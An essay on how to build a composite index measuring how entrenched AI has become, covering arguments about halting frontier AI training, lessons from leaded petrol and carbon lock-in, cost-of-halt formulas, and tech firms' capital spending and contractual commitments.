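# Designing a composite index of AI entrenchment from public data

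## Why anyone would want to measure how entrenched AI has become

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and frontier development is the work of training models that surpass them. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to be able to stop that work, now or later, because they think it may become too dangerous. They fear that stopping it is getting harder as investors, firms and public services come to rely on AI. An index of AI entrenchment would be a way to check this, using a single number, recalculated from public data every quarter or year, to show how costly and politically difficult stopping would be.

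A halt, in this context, is an enforced stop to training AI models more capable than the strongest existing ones. People would go on using the models they already have, because training, the long computation that produces a model, is separate from running the finished model. Training also needs far more hardware. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the requirement at 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips for training a frontier model and only a few for running it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit whose main concern is that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The paper also describes what a halt might involve. States would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computation, move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that makes powerful models cheaper to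 train, and check on one another.

Some writers use the word more broadly. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose a worldwide "Halt" to both developing and deploying frontier systems until the field can justify starting again, which they think might take decades. Such a halt could cost far more, because firms might lose tools they already use.

### The argument for an index

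Governments may one day want to halt AI, but spending on AI and dependence on it make a halt more expensive. Anyone who wants to keep that option therefore needs to know how fast the expense is growing.

Accepting that governments may want to halt AI doesn't require believing that they should. Barnett asks only whether governments could still restrain AI if they came to want to, and that option can be worth keeping even for a government that never uses it. Barnett and Scher, who do think a halt will be necessary, say it should be uncontroversial that humanity ought to be able to stop, whatever people think of stopping. Prominent AI companies, as well as campaigners, have called for slower development. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), gives a reason to prepare before anyone has proof of danger: nobody can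 reliably predict when AI systems will acquire dangerous capabilities. It also calls for a long halt, on the ground that five years might not be enough. Any calculation of a halt's cost depends on whether it lasts two years or twenty.

Barnett attributes the rising costs to investors building data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving, and to the integration of AI into the economy, the military and daily life. In *We need a hardware moratorium now*, one campaigner credits AI investment with between 20% and 40% of US economic growth in 2025 and concludes that a halt today would probably cause a survivable recession, while a later halt may be impossible. People with no interest in a halt share this worry. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study of American critical infrastructure, warn that operators of power grids, transport and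 communications are building AI into their core functions, and that reversing course may become prohibitively costly. They also expect AI to displace staff, which would leave fewer people able to step in. They recommend making the systems more resilient.

If people keep their existing models under a halt, a power company that depends on those models loses only the improvements it was counting on. Barnett wants existing models to stay in use so that a halt does not disrupt the people who rely on them. Dependence on current models therefore makes a halt harder only indirectly. Barnett describes two ways this could happen. States that do not trust one another's monitoring might insist on powering chips down altogether, and once somebody has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to police how models are run as well as how they are trained. Users who fear losing their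 tools may also oppose a halt that would not take them away. How much of this belongs in the index depends on the exact definition of entrenchment.

AI need not keep getting harder to remove, either. In *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman predicts that nervous lenders and a hostile public will force companies to postpone or cancel many of the data centres they have announced. For systems already in use, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation can keep every legal right to switch a system off and still be unable to, because it has no workable alternative. Independent backup systems, staff who still know the job and rehearsed transitions all make an interruption less disruptive.

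Halting AI could become more expensive and more popular in the same year. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) argues that the closer AI comes to doing most jobs as well as skilled people, the more money there is in continuing and the harder industry will lobby. But it also concedes that people who lose their jobs to AI may become angry enough to outweigh those pressures. These opposing effects are hard to capture in a single number, but they are also a reason to measure, since nobody can work out from first principles which will prevail.

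The speed at which AI is becoming entrenched affects how long governments can wait before acting. If entrenchment is rising slowly, they can wait for better evidence of danger and build international trust in the meantime. If it is rising fast, waiting could make AI much harder to restrain. Barnett, however, concludes that no reliable indicators exist before a point of no return, and that governments should act early instead of watching for signals. The paper lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, including smuggled chips, more efficient training methods and the release of a dangerous model. Societal dependence is also on the list, and Barnett classes it as difficult to reverse, compared with five others that are almost impossible to reverse. An entrenchment index could therefore stay at a comfortable level while governments lost the ability to restrain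 AI for some other reason.

### The case against

Plenty of people accept that AI is becoming harder to give up but draw the opposite conclusion, because they attribute this to its usefulness. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* makes the argument most bluntly, claiming that once AI can substitute for human labour, it will drive nearly all growth and innovation, so stopping it would amount to stopping technology. The essay compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held back most later progress even though electricity was nominally a single technology.

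A commenter on the essay replied that growth would still accelerate to more than 5% a year even if AI stood still at 2027 levels, because firms would keep adapting existing models to robots and other uses. The essayist doubted it, partly because limits on chips would also slow robot training. Neither offered data, but their disagreement matters more for an index than the analogy does. If most of the benefit comes from spreading existing models, halting AI development would do little economic harm even in an economy full of AI, but it would do a lot if most of the benefit comes from the next model.

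The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts the cost in lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from a deliberately simple choice between building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) at once and never building it. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, that medicine developed with superintelligence would raise this to 1,400, and that building it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. Building it then lengthens the average life whenever

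(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends on counting only people who already exist, and on leaving out the possibility of waiting. When Bostrom lets the risk fall over time as safety research advances, some delay often becomes worthwhile, typically a matter of years in single digits unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. For many settings the best course is to move quickly to the capability and then pause briefly before full deployment. But a pause at that moment would come when AI is worth the most, which is when Dickens expects pausing to be hardest. Someone persuaded by Bostrom's model still has a reason to ask whether the brake will work.

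Others think slowing AI is the wrong priority. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, argues that even someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe should oppose a pause. If the United States stopped alone, chips, capital and talent would regroup elsewhere, so a pause would need an enforceable treaty, and politicians facing an election would pass the domestic pause and put off the treaty. Leicht would rather start with transparency rules, then add independent audits of AI companies, then narrow fixes for the problems the audits find. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want the effort to go into reforming institutions and making society more resilient. They fault some of the industry's critics for treating slower progress as the main protection, though they grant that slowing down can buy valuable time.

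These objections apply more to building the machinery of a halt than to collecting statistics, which takes few resources by comparison. But they do affect how the index should be designed. A campaigner would see a rise in the index as bad news, while the electricity essayist would see it as a measure of how much good a halt would destroy. The index can estimate what would be lost in a halt, but not whether a halt is worth that loss. Treating every increase as a danger would presuppose an answer to that question.

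### What kind of number it would be

A composite index combines several indicators into one number by a stated rule. An indicator is a single measured series, such as yearly capital spending. A familiar example is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations introduced in 1990. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), a paper on Stanford's system for comparing countries' strength in AI, cites it as a precedent. The Human Development Index covers health, education and income, which are measured in different units and so are put on a common scale before being combined. Because the index is a single number, a country with long lives and poor schools can score the same as one with short lives and good schools.

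Statisticians disagree about whether a composite index is worth this drawback. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), the standard manual, describes two schools. One holds that a single summary number can capture something real and attract the attention of the press, and so of policymakers. The other would publish a good set of indicators without combining them, because the weights are arbitrary. The second school has a strong case here, because nobody knows how many billions of dollars in signed leases should count for as much as one hospital system that cannot function without AI.

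An index of AI entrenchment faces a timing problem that the Human Development Index does not. A company signs a lease on a data centre well before anyone depends on what will run inside it, so the lease is a leading signal, one expected to move before dependence does. Revenue from AI and the share of work done with it are lagging signals, which move once dependence exists. Leading signals give early warning but can be false, and if Krugman is right about cancelled projects, many current ones are. Lagging signals are more reliable, but by the time they move, AI is already harder to give up. Economists and the OECD have long built leading indicators for booms and recessions, but the handbook leaves these out because they use quite different statistical methods. An entrenchment index needs both kinds of signal, so there is no ready-made method for building one.

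As of December 2026, no established index of AI entrenchment, dependence or lock-in appears to exist. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) surveys the field, but most AI indexes measure something else. The OECD's AI index measures national capabilities and progress in carrying out the organisation's policy recommendations. A country could score well on it and still be able to halt AI with little disruption. *The AI Power Disparity Index* is more closely related. It proposes a composite measure of who holds power over AI and how that distribution is changing, but it doesn't measure how disruptive a halt would be.

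The nearest thing to a measure of dependence works on a much smaller scale. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) defines a Dependency Ratio for a person working with an AI system:

*D* = *Q*<sub>A</sub> / *Q*<sub>HA</sub>,

where *Q*<sub>A</sub> is the quality of the AI's work alone and *Q*<sub>HA</sub> the quality of the joint work. If the AI alone would score 72 and the pair scores 80, *D* is 0.9, inside the band from 0.8 to 1.0 that the paper labels AI-dominated. Even for one pair the formula omits what matters most for entrenchment, namely how well the person would do if the AI were gone. A surgeon and a trainee could have the same *D* and very different prospects without the machine. Adding up such ratios over an economy would not repair that.

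### Who would use it

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill, which Leicht discusses, for a moratorium on building data centres in the United States. Members of Congress have to decide whether to act now or wait for firmer evidence of danger. A fast-rising index would be one reason to act now, because a halt would be harder to impose once AI was more entrenched. A member who opposes any halt might still use the index to decide how soon to pass the cheaper preparations that Barnett recommends, such as tracking where AI chips are.

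Treaty negotiators would need a separate index value for each country. Leicht points out that a single state that refuses to join could become the industry's new home, so negotiators would want to know which governments stand to lose most before deciding what exemptions or compensation to offer them. They would also have to decide how long a halt to ask for. A world total would be of little use for either decision.

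For campaigners the decision is about timing: whether to press for an immediate halt, as Dickens does, or to spend years building a coalition for a later one. They are also the users most likely to quote the index when it suits them and forget it when it does not. (The OECD handbook lists misuse in support of a desired policy among the standard hazards of composite indicators, and the hazard applies just as much to AI companies, which could cite a high reading as proof that a halt has become unaffordable.)

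Financial supervisors may have no view on halting AI, but they must decide whether to make banks and funds prepare for a sudden stop in AI investment, whatever its cause. Finance experts disagree about how worried to be. In Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026), Darrell Duffie of Stanford says that circular funding between AI firms and their suppliers makes the system more fragile. Jonathan Parker of MIT replies, in effect, that when chip makers lend to their own customers, the losses stay inside the industry and away from banks and pension funds. If Parker is right, halting even a very large boom could do fairly little financial damage outside the industry, and an index that measured only the boom's size in dollars would overstate entrenchment.

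A supervisor and a campaigner would want different things from an index of AI entrenchment, and one index may not be able to serve both. Its designer must decide what to combine, which sources to use, and whether any value of the index could credibly serve as a threshold for action.

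## What entrenchment means and how it differs from size, use and market power

Decades before modern AI, people already feared that they would lose the ability to stop a technology as they came to rely on it. The classic statement of this fear is Collingridge's *The social control of technology* (1980), which describes a "dilemma of control". While a technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its social effects well enough to know what to change. By the time they can see the effects, so much of the economy and daily life depends on the technology that changing it is expensive and slow.

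A technology becomes entrenched, on this account, as others adjust to it. One example is lead in petrol, the subject of a thesis that Collingridge supervised (McEvoy, 1979). Refiners added lead because it was a cheap way to raise octane. Carmakers then designed engines that needed high-octane fuel, and nobody could take the lead out without also changing the engines or the refineries. The United States outlawed lead in car fuel in 1986, more than sixty years after its introduction, partly because lead ruins a newer technology, the catalytic converter (Type Investigations, 2000). In New Zealand the removal took over two decades, according to *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* (Wilson and Horrocks, 2008). Ignorance cannot explain that delay, because researchers there had themselves studied the harm to children's thinking and behaviour.

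Laws and habits, as well as machines, adjust to a technology. Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, asks how much would have to change for people to live without cars, and notes that governments write policies and create institutions around any widely used technology, which then make it look legitimate. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) adds that users build social practices around a technology and may not accept its removal, whatever the financial cost. Entrenchment is a matter of degree, and some writers reserve the term "lock-in" for the extreme case. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artficial Intelligence* (2025) uses it to mean that a past choice has effectively made the alternatives inaccessible.

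Genus and Stirling (2018) complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's thinking. They recover several ideas that are more useful for an index than the dilemma itself. One is "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that turns out to be mistaken. If the remedy is a halt, control cost is close to what an entrenchment index would estimate. They also recover obstacles that Collingridge listed alongside entrenchment: competition between firms or states, dogmatic experts, and scale. Collingridge looked for signs of troublesome scale in nuclear power, big irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. The signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, all of which a large AI training cluster has.

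Another of these ideas, the "hedging circle", comes from energy planning. Planners expect demand to grow and build power stations in case it does. Consumers then use more because supply is plentiful, which makes the forecast look right. The same could easily happen with data centres. Firms would build for the demand they expect and sell spare capacity cheaply, and customers would reorganise their work around cheap AI. Spending on data centres would then help cause the dependence it is supposed to predict.

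None of this makes entrenchment inevitable. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. He advised keeping several technical options open and preferring those with low fixed costs. Kuilman suggests limiting how many people may use a system. An index should therefore be able to fall as well as rise. One of Genus and Stirling's criticisms is that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it, but never explained how to decide who they are. This problem also applies to an index, because anyone who adds up the cost of a halt has to decide whose costs to count.

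### How climate researchers measured it

Collingridge's control cost has no obvious unit. Climate researchers have come closer to measuring what they call carbon lock-in, the tendency of equipment that burns fossil fuels to persist and keep out cleaner alternatives. In *Assessing carbon lock-in* (2015), Erickson, Kartha and colleagues set out to gauge its speed, strength and scale for power plants, buildings, industry and transport.

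They begin with how long the equipment lasts, since the owner of a power plant decides whether to replace it far less often than the owner of a light bulb. For strength they use the carbon price, a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide, that would make it worth retiring the equipment early. That price is the one at which running the old equipment costs as much as building and running its cleanest practical replacement:

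*p* = (*L* − *M*) / *e*,

where *L* is the full cost of a unit of output from the replacement, *M* the running cost of a unit from the old equipment, and *e* the tonnes of carbon dioxide that each unit saves. If clean electricity costs $70 a unit, an old coal plant runs for $40, and switching saves one tonne, the price is $30. What the owner once paid to build the coal plant doesn't come into it. That money has gone whether the plant runs or not.

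To measure scale, they compare two scenarios from the International Energy Agency, one continuing business as usual and one consistent with 2°C of warming. They then count the lifetime emissions of equipment that firms and households would install between 2015 and 2030 in the first scenario but not in the second. A country that builds two coal plants a year when the low-carbon path allows for one is over-committing a plant's lifetime emissions every year. Three kinds of equipment stood out:

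| Equipment | Over-committed CO₂ (billion tonnes) | Carbon price for early retirement | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal power plants | 200 | about $30 a tonne | 45 years on average |
| Gas power plants | 25 | $20 a tonne | decades |
| Petrol and diesel cars | 14 | over $1,000 a tonne | relatively short |

Coal accounts for about three quarters of the 270 billion tonnes in the study, and Erickson and colleagues rank it among the greatest risks. Cars are a distant third by emissions but are more than thirty times as expensive as coal to retire early. The ranking depends on the scenarios, and gas is especially uncertain because its price fluctuates. Erickson and colleagues sensibly plot the measures together on a chart instead of combining them into one score, and they advise policymakers to worry most about investments that rate highly on all or most of them.

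Lifetime is the easiest part of this to apply to AI. Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio (2025), in *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry*, take about four years as the typical life of AI computing infrastructure, so a five-year halt would outlast most of the chips in use when it began. A coal plant can outlast several governments' climate policies, which makes AI much less entrenched than coal on this measure. But buildings, power connections and supply chains last longer than chips, and the routines that customers have built around AI have no rated lifetime.

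The counterpart of the carbon price would be a payment: how much would a developer need each year to be no worse off for not training its next model? Here, too, past spending drops out. An owner who may no longer train on a cluster can still use it to run existing models, so the loss is the difference between those two incomes, and it could be far smaller than the construction bill. This is a strong reason not to read the billions already spent on data centres as the cost of a halt. (The owners and their lenders will still lobby as if it were.)

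Scale is harder to measure for AI than for carbon emissions, because AI has no equivalent of the tonne. The closest equivalent to over-committed emissions might be the computing capacity that firms build beyond what existing models need. Calculating it would require a baseline path on which a halt remained feasible, and no agreed scenario of that kind seems to exist. More fundamentally, cuts in emissions add up, so a carbon price that closes coal plants does some good even if every car stays on the road. A halt to AI development, however, could fail if a single capable developer carries on. The difficulty of stopping the most reluctant developer may therefore matter more than the average difficulty across developers.

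Erickson and colleagues also measure the political and social advantages that dominant technologies enjoy, but an AI index should not reuse this measure. They divide a technology's market share in 2030 on the high-carbon path by its share on the low-carbon path. For coal, that is 44% divided by 23%, or 1.9. They chose market share as a simple proxy, reasoning that supporting institutions grow with the technology, and suggested better indicators for more detailed work, such as campaign contributions, jobs and consumer habits. In an AI index, this proxy would assume that a bigger industry is more entrenched, which is what the index is meant to test.

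### The answer depends on what is halted

Entrenchment is how costly and politically difficult a specified halt would be at a given date. Specifying a halt means stating which activities must stop, in which countries and for how long. The cost is gross, before subtracting any harm the halt prevents, because a halt can be well worth making and still be difficult. Removing lead from petrol was both. A 1985 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency, cited by Type Investigations, estimated that lead-related heart disease had killed as many as 5,000 Americans a year before the phase-out. How much cost a government would accept is a separate question, since that depends on how frightened people are as well as on what they would lose.

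For any one activity, such as translating documents or designing drugs, the cost of a halt is roughly

*C* = (*V* − *A*) + *S*,

where *V* is what the activity would have been worth without the halt, *A* is what it is worth using the best alternative that the halt still allows, and *S* is the one-off cost of switching. The total is the sum over all activities and years.

If governments stop only the training of more capable models, the best alternative to the next model is the current one, which people already have and know how to use. *A* is then high and *S* is close to zero. If governments also stop the use of existing models, the alternative is older software or human labour. *A* drops, and *S* may be large because firms must hire and retrain staff and rewrite their procedures.

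Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose AI is worth 100 a year to a country, of which people could recover 60 by other means if they lost AI altogether. Suppose too that new models would add another 10 each year, and that switching away from AI would cost 30, once. The total losses would be:

| Length of halt | Stopping training only | Stopping training and use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 80 |
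| 3 years | 60 | 210 |
| 10 years | 550 | 980 |

Stopping both training and use costs eight times as much as stopping training alone in the first year. After ten years it costs less than twice as much, because by then the growth that the country has missed outweighs everything else. Both columns are crude, since people would find better substitutes over time. The most important number in the example is the 10, the yearly gain from new models, which is also the number the electricity essayist and the commenter disagreed about.

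The two halts would also hurt different people. After a halt to training, customers would keep paying for the models they already use, so developers' revenue would hold up at first. But developers' share prices would fall as soon as investors believed the halt was real, because developers are investing in the expectation of rapid growth. Pirrone and colleagues find that leading developers' yearly investment in infrastructure averages 48% of four years' revenue, or nearly two years' revenue. Chip makers would lose orders soon after share prices fell.

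Revenue might then start to slip, because a ban on going beyond the strongest existing models would still let weaker developers catch up, and several firms selling equally good models would probably compete on price. The leaders would lose money, but much of it would go to their customers as savings, so that part should not count as a loss to the whole country. The cost of a halt to training depends on what developers and their customers expect to gain from it. Pirrone and colleagues put training costs at an average of 4.9% of revenue, but that small share doesn't show that training would be easy to give up.

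The losses from a halt to training would fall mainly on a fairly small group of rich companies, their investors and their suppliers. The losses from a halt to use would fall on anyone who works with AI. It isn't obvious which halt would be politically harder. Erickson and colleagues observe that political systems respond more readily to powerful actors in mature industries than to smaller, less coordinated ones, which suggests that a halt to training could meet fierce resistance even if the total losses were small. Ordinary users are less organised, but they have many more votes.

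The index should focus on a halt to training and report any figure for halting use separately. This makes some of the most readily available statistics less useful than they look. For example, the number of people who use AI at work mostly indicates how much would be lost if existing models were taken away. How much customers and investors are counting on the next model is more relevant to a halt to training, but harder to observe.

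### Power, supply and skill

Several existing measures seem close to measuring entrenchment, including the AI Power Disparity Index, which is so far a proposal without data. It treats power as a relation between two parties, such as a technology company and a government, and considers what resources the first has, how it can use them, which of the second's actions it can influence and how strongly, and what burden this places on each side. A company's power over legislators would certainly make a halt more difficult politically, but market concentration can also make a halt easier, because inspectors could watch three large developers more closely than three hundred small ones. A government could also break up a monopoly without making anyone less dependent on its products. It is therefore unclear whether concentration should raise or lower an entrenchment score.

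The index by Pirrone and colleagues measures how vulnerable the supply of frontier models is to disruption. It scores five inputs (computing hardware, energy, capital, talent and data) from 0 to 1 for vulnerability and combines them as

1 − ∏(1 − *V*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>α<sub>i</sub></sup>,

where *V*<sub>i</sub> is the vulnerability of an input and α<sub>i</sub> its weight. The reason for multiplying is that the inputs cannot replace one another: chips are useless without electricity, however many there are. If any input reaches a vulnerability of 1, so does the whole index.

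The index was 0.823 for the six developers of the leading models in November 2025, or 0.549 with equal weights throughout. Applying the published formula to the published scores for the five inputs gives about 0.81 and 0.59 instead, so the exact figures deserve some caution. When Pirrone and colleagues left out two of the measures they trusted least, the energy score reached its maximum and raised the index to 1. They regard this as strengthening their conclusion, but it could equally show how much a multiplicative index can depend on one doubtful input.

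Whatever the right figure, a vulnerable supply chain is different from an entrenched technology and may help a government that wants a halt. According to Pirrone and colleagues, Taiwan has 92% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced chips. An earthquake there could interrupt frontier training without anyone choosing to stop it. A government that did choose to stop would have few factories to monitor, which would make a halt easier to enforce but would not reduce the harm to the people affected. If those people also depend heavily on AI, the combination is dangerous because they could lose it suddenly and without a plan.

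Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) discuss that danger in *AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*. They use "AI lock-in" to mean excessive reliance that erodes people's skills and their ability to function independently, and that leaves whole systems exposed when AI becomes unavailable. They think it is already emerging at the individual, societal and national levels, and that service failures or geopolitical conflict could make it much worse. *Brainrot* (2026) makes a related argument about skill loss and addiction to AI assistants, and reviews studies that link over-reliance to a greater risk of cognitive decline.

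In the formula for the cost of a halt, lost skill lowers *A*, the value of managing without AI. It can therefore greatly raise the cost of a halt to use while adding almost nothing to the cost of a halt to training, since people would still have the models they rely on. Lost skill can also be bad even if AI is always available, as when a student never learns to write an essay. Addiction is more of a political problem, because people who feel attached to an assistant may fight to keep it even when its economic value to them is small.

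*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers a useful test for organisations: whether they could take delegated work back in practice. A bank could pass this test even if it used AI systems heavily.

### Hard cases

Coal is about the closest example in the carbon study of a very large industry that is cheap to stop. Retiring plants early would take a carbon price of only about $30 a tonne, lower than for most other technologies, but most countries charged less than that in 2015. Coal would count as easy to give up under a definition based on cost alone, so the definition has a political half to cover such cases.

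An AI version might be a boom in training clusters for models that have no customers yet. Spending would be enormous, and a halt would ruin some investors, but hardly anyone else would have adjusted to the technology. By the definition above, AI would be less entrenched than its size suggested. Construction workers and towns expecting new data centres would still object to a halt, though, and their opposition would grow as building continued.

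Leaded fuel for small aircraft is the reverse case, a small use that was hard to end. In 2000, fourteen years after the United States had outlawed lead in petrol for cars, sellers still supplied leaded fuel for propeller planes, which used far less of it than cars had. A small AI system could become just as hard to remove. Suppose a few power companies use a specialised model to balance their grids, and retire the engineers who used to do the job. The model might earn too little to be visible in any national statistic, but switching it off could still black out a region. The model would add a lot to the cost of halting use, but little to the cost of halting training unless the companies also needed a better model, for example because their grids were about to outgrow the old one.

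A technology can also be widely used and have easy substitutes. ChatGPT had 557 million monthly users by mid-2025, according to figures that Pirrone and colleagues cite, but that count doesn't show what those people would do without it. Someone who asks a chatbot to suggest dinner recipes can go back to a cookbook the same evening, while someone who runs a small business with it may be stuck. User surveys could separate the two if they asked about losing all chatbots, not only ChatGPT. People who say they could easily give up ChatGPT may be thinking of moving to a rival, which a halt to use would also take away.

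## Capital spending and contracts as leading signals

The main leading signals for an entrenchment index are companies' spending commitments, mostly for data centres, where AI models are trained and run. American companies must report much of this committed money to the securities regulator, so it is better documented than most aspects of AI. But some commitments are far easier to cancel than others, and even a binding one may do little to make halting AI harder.

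### From announcement to finished building

Announcements are the easiest signals to reverse. A company can announce a data centre before it has a power connection or a lender, then drop the project with no change to its accounts. If Krugman is right that companies will cancel or postpone many announced projects, an index based on press releases would overstate growth.

Yearly guidance, the capital expenditure (capex) forecast that managers give investors, is somewhat firmer, because managers who miss it have to explain themselves to shareholders. In its second-quarter results, for example, Meta (2026) forecast capex of $130 billion to $145 billion for the year. But managers can revise guidance every quarter, and it rarely extends far ahead. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) covers the five biggest spenders: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta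 and Oracle. As of June, none had filed formal guidance for 2027, and Microsoft's filings contained no annual guidance at all. The paper uses a 2026 forecast of $180 billion for Alphabet, Google's owner. By October the forecast had risen to between $195 billion and $205 billion, judging by spending to date and the amount left for the final quarter, as given in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).

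Companies disclose firmer commitments in their quarterly and annual reports. The table uses Alphabet's (2026) report for the quarter ending in June and adds the October guidance for comparison.

| Form of advance money | Where to find it | Alphabet's figure | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcements | Press releases | No total in the accounts | Drop the project |
| Yearly guidance | Earnings releases and calls | $195–205 billion for 2026 | Revise it next quarter |
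| Purchase obligations | Discussion of cash needs; note on commitments | $811.0 billion | Renegotiate, or pay to leave |
| Leases not yet started | Note on leases | $85.2 billion | Find another use or another tenant |
| Long-term debt | Balance sheet; note on debt | $98.2 billion | Refinance |
| Assets not yet in service | Note on property and equipment | $122.8 billion | Put them to another use or sell them |

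Purchase obligations are contracts to buy things that haven't been delivered yet. Alphabet's are mainly for technical equipment, and $200.7 billion of them are short-term, about as much as its 2026 capex. Alphabet's purchase obligations also include energy contracts that run as late as 2054. These generally require the company to pay for a minimum amount of energy even if it doesn't use it, and to pay a fee if it leaves early.

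Leases do not appear on the balance sheet until they start, so Alphabet's recorded debts exclude the $85.2 billion it has committed to future leases, most of them for data centres. These leases start between 2026 and 2031 and have non-cancellable terms of one to 26 years. Alphabet's long-term debt, which is on the balance sheet, more than doubled in the first six months of 2026, and some of the new notes are not due until 2126. Alphabet says only that this borrowing is for "general corporate purposes", so an index cannot count all of it as money for AI.

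Adding up the rows would count the same money several times. When Alphabet orders chips, it takes on a purchase obligation. When the chips arrive, the obligation disappears and they become an asset. If Alphabet borrowed to pay for them, the purchase also appears as debt. An index should therefore follow money from one stage to the next, or use only one stage.

Guarantees are another kind of commitment, and they fit none of the rows. Alphabet has guaranteed some of the payments that other companies owe on data centres, with a maximum exposure of $43.8 billion in June, up from $16.9 billion six months earlier. It pays only if those companies default, in which case it may take over their leases. This might cost Alphabet very little in ordinary years, but a halt could push many of those companies into default at once. An index of entrenchment should therefore probably weight such guarantees more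 heavily than a normal credit analyst would.

### Why the published totals disagree

Capex totals for the same year can differ by tens of billions of dollars without any of them being wrong. For 2025, Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), puts the four companies' total at about $410 billion. Wachter and Wachter give $360 billion for the same four companies, or $381 billion with Oracle. Microsoft probably explains most of the gap, because their figure for it covers the year to June 2025 and so misses six months of fast-rising spending.

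For 2026, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) lists planned spending of about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta, for a total of $740 billion. Wachter and Wachter's forecasts for the same four companies add up to $690 billion. Amazon and Alphabet have raised their plans since those forecasts, but part of the difference arises because the higher total uses the top of each range and the lower one uses the middle. An index that switched from the middle to the top would show an increase even if the companies' plans had not changed.

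Total commitments are several times larger because they cover many years. Bloomberg added up the commitments in the same five companies' latest filings and found more than $3 trillion. According to 凤凰网's *3万亿美元AI豪赌* (2026), a Chinese summary of the count, future leases make up about $1.3 trillion and other purchases about $1.9 trillion. The count excludes existing leases and debt. The Irish Times' *Will the US's gigantic $3.8tn bet on AI backfire?* (2026) has a higher figure in its headline. The difference could easily come from including more companies, including the debts that Bloomberg omitted, or counting in a different way.

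A trillion dollars of commitments is also hard to interpret without knowing when the payments are due. Alphabet's commitments rose almost eightfold in a year, while its capex in the first half of 2026 was only about double that of a year earlier. Much of the rise probably comes from longer contracts. Of the $811 billion, Alphabet lists $707 billion as fixed or guaranteed payments under contracts with more than a year to run, and expects to fulfil most of them by 2030. Spread evenly over four and a half years, that is about $157 billion a year, less than it plans to spend on capex in 2026. A company that signed for five years' worth of chips at once would be somewhat more committed than one that bought the same chips year by year, but its total could make it look five times as committed.

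Meta's commitments have grown at a similar pace. In March it had about $183 billion of leases that had not started and $238 billion of other commitments, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in its quarterly filing. BTW Media reported that these had reached $279 billion and $349 billion by June, and Bloomberg put the total at over $800 billion in October. Slightly less than half of that total is for data centre leases, payable over as long as 30 years. If every lease ran for 30 years, the rent would average about $13 billion a year, less than a tenth of Meta's capex in 2026.

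Some of the money has little to do with AI. Meta's total includes consumer hardware such as headsets, and Alphabet's and Amazon's include content licences. The capex figures have the same problem, since Amazon builds warehouses as well as data centres. Wachter and Wachter handle this by measuring the change over time. The five companies spent about $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023, before the boom, so most of their spending above that level is probably for AI. An index could do the same, but it would miss any AI spending in 2022.

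Double counting between suppliers and customers is harder to remove. Meta's commitments are mostly for computing capacity rented from other companies and for its own equipment. It has signed large contracts with Google and Oracle, which must then buy chips to serve it. The $3 trillion includes both Meta's promise to pay Google and Google's promise to pay its chip suppliers, although there is only one set of chips. Alphabet's filing, which gives some idea of the possible overlap, reports that customers had signed contracts for $513.9 billion of future Google Cloud services. That figure includes ordinary cloud services and customers outside the five companies, so it is not an estimate of the double counting, but it is large enough to make the $3 trillion an unreliable measure of how much will be built.

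Capex mostly avoids this problem, because a company that rents computing capacity as a service records the payments as running costs. Wachter and Wachter can therefore include smaller companies that own data centres, such as CoreWeave, without counting any building twice. Together with xAI, these companies spent about $38 billion in 2025. An index should use capex to measure how much companies are building, and commitments to show how far into the future they are obliged to pay, preferably with a separate figure for each year in which payments fall due.

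### How much of it serves the frontier

Even spending that is certainly for AI may have little to do with training more capable models. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how much of the world's working AI computing power the leading developers used at the end of 2025. OpenAI had published the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents, 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI converted into the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, or 10% to 15% of the world total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had around 20% to 30%. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the total, but they used much of it for cloud customers and for choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI guesses that their frontier teams had about half of that third. Those teams and the other three companies therefore probably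 had less than half of the world's AI computing power.

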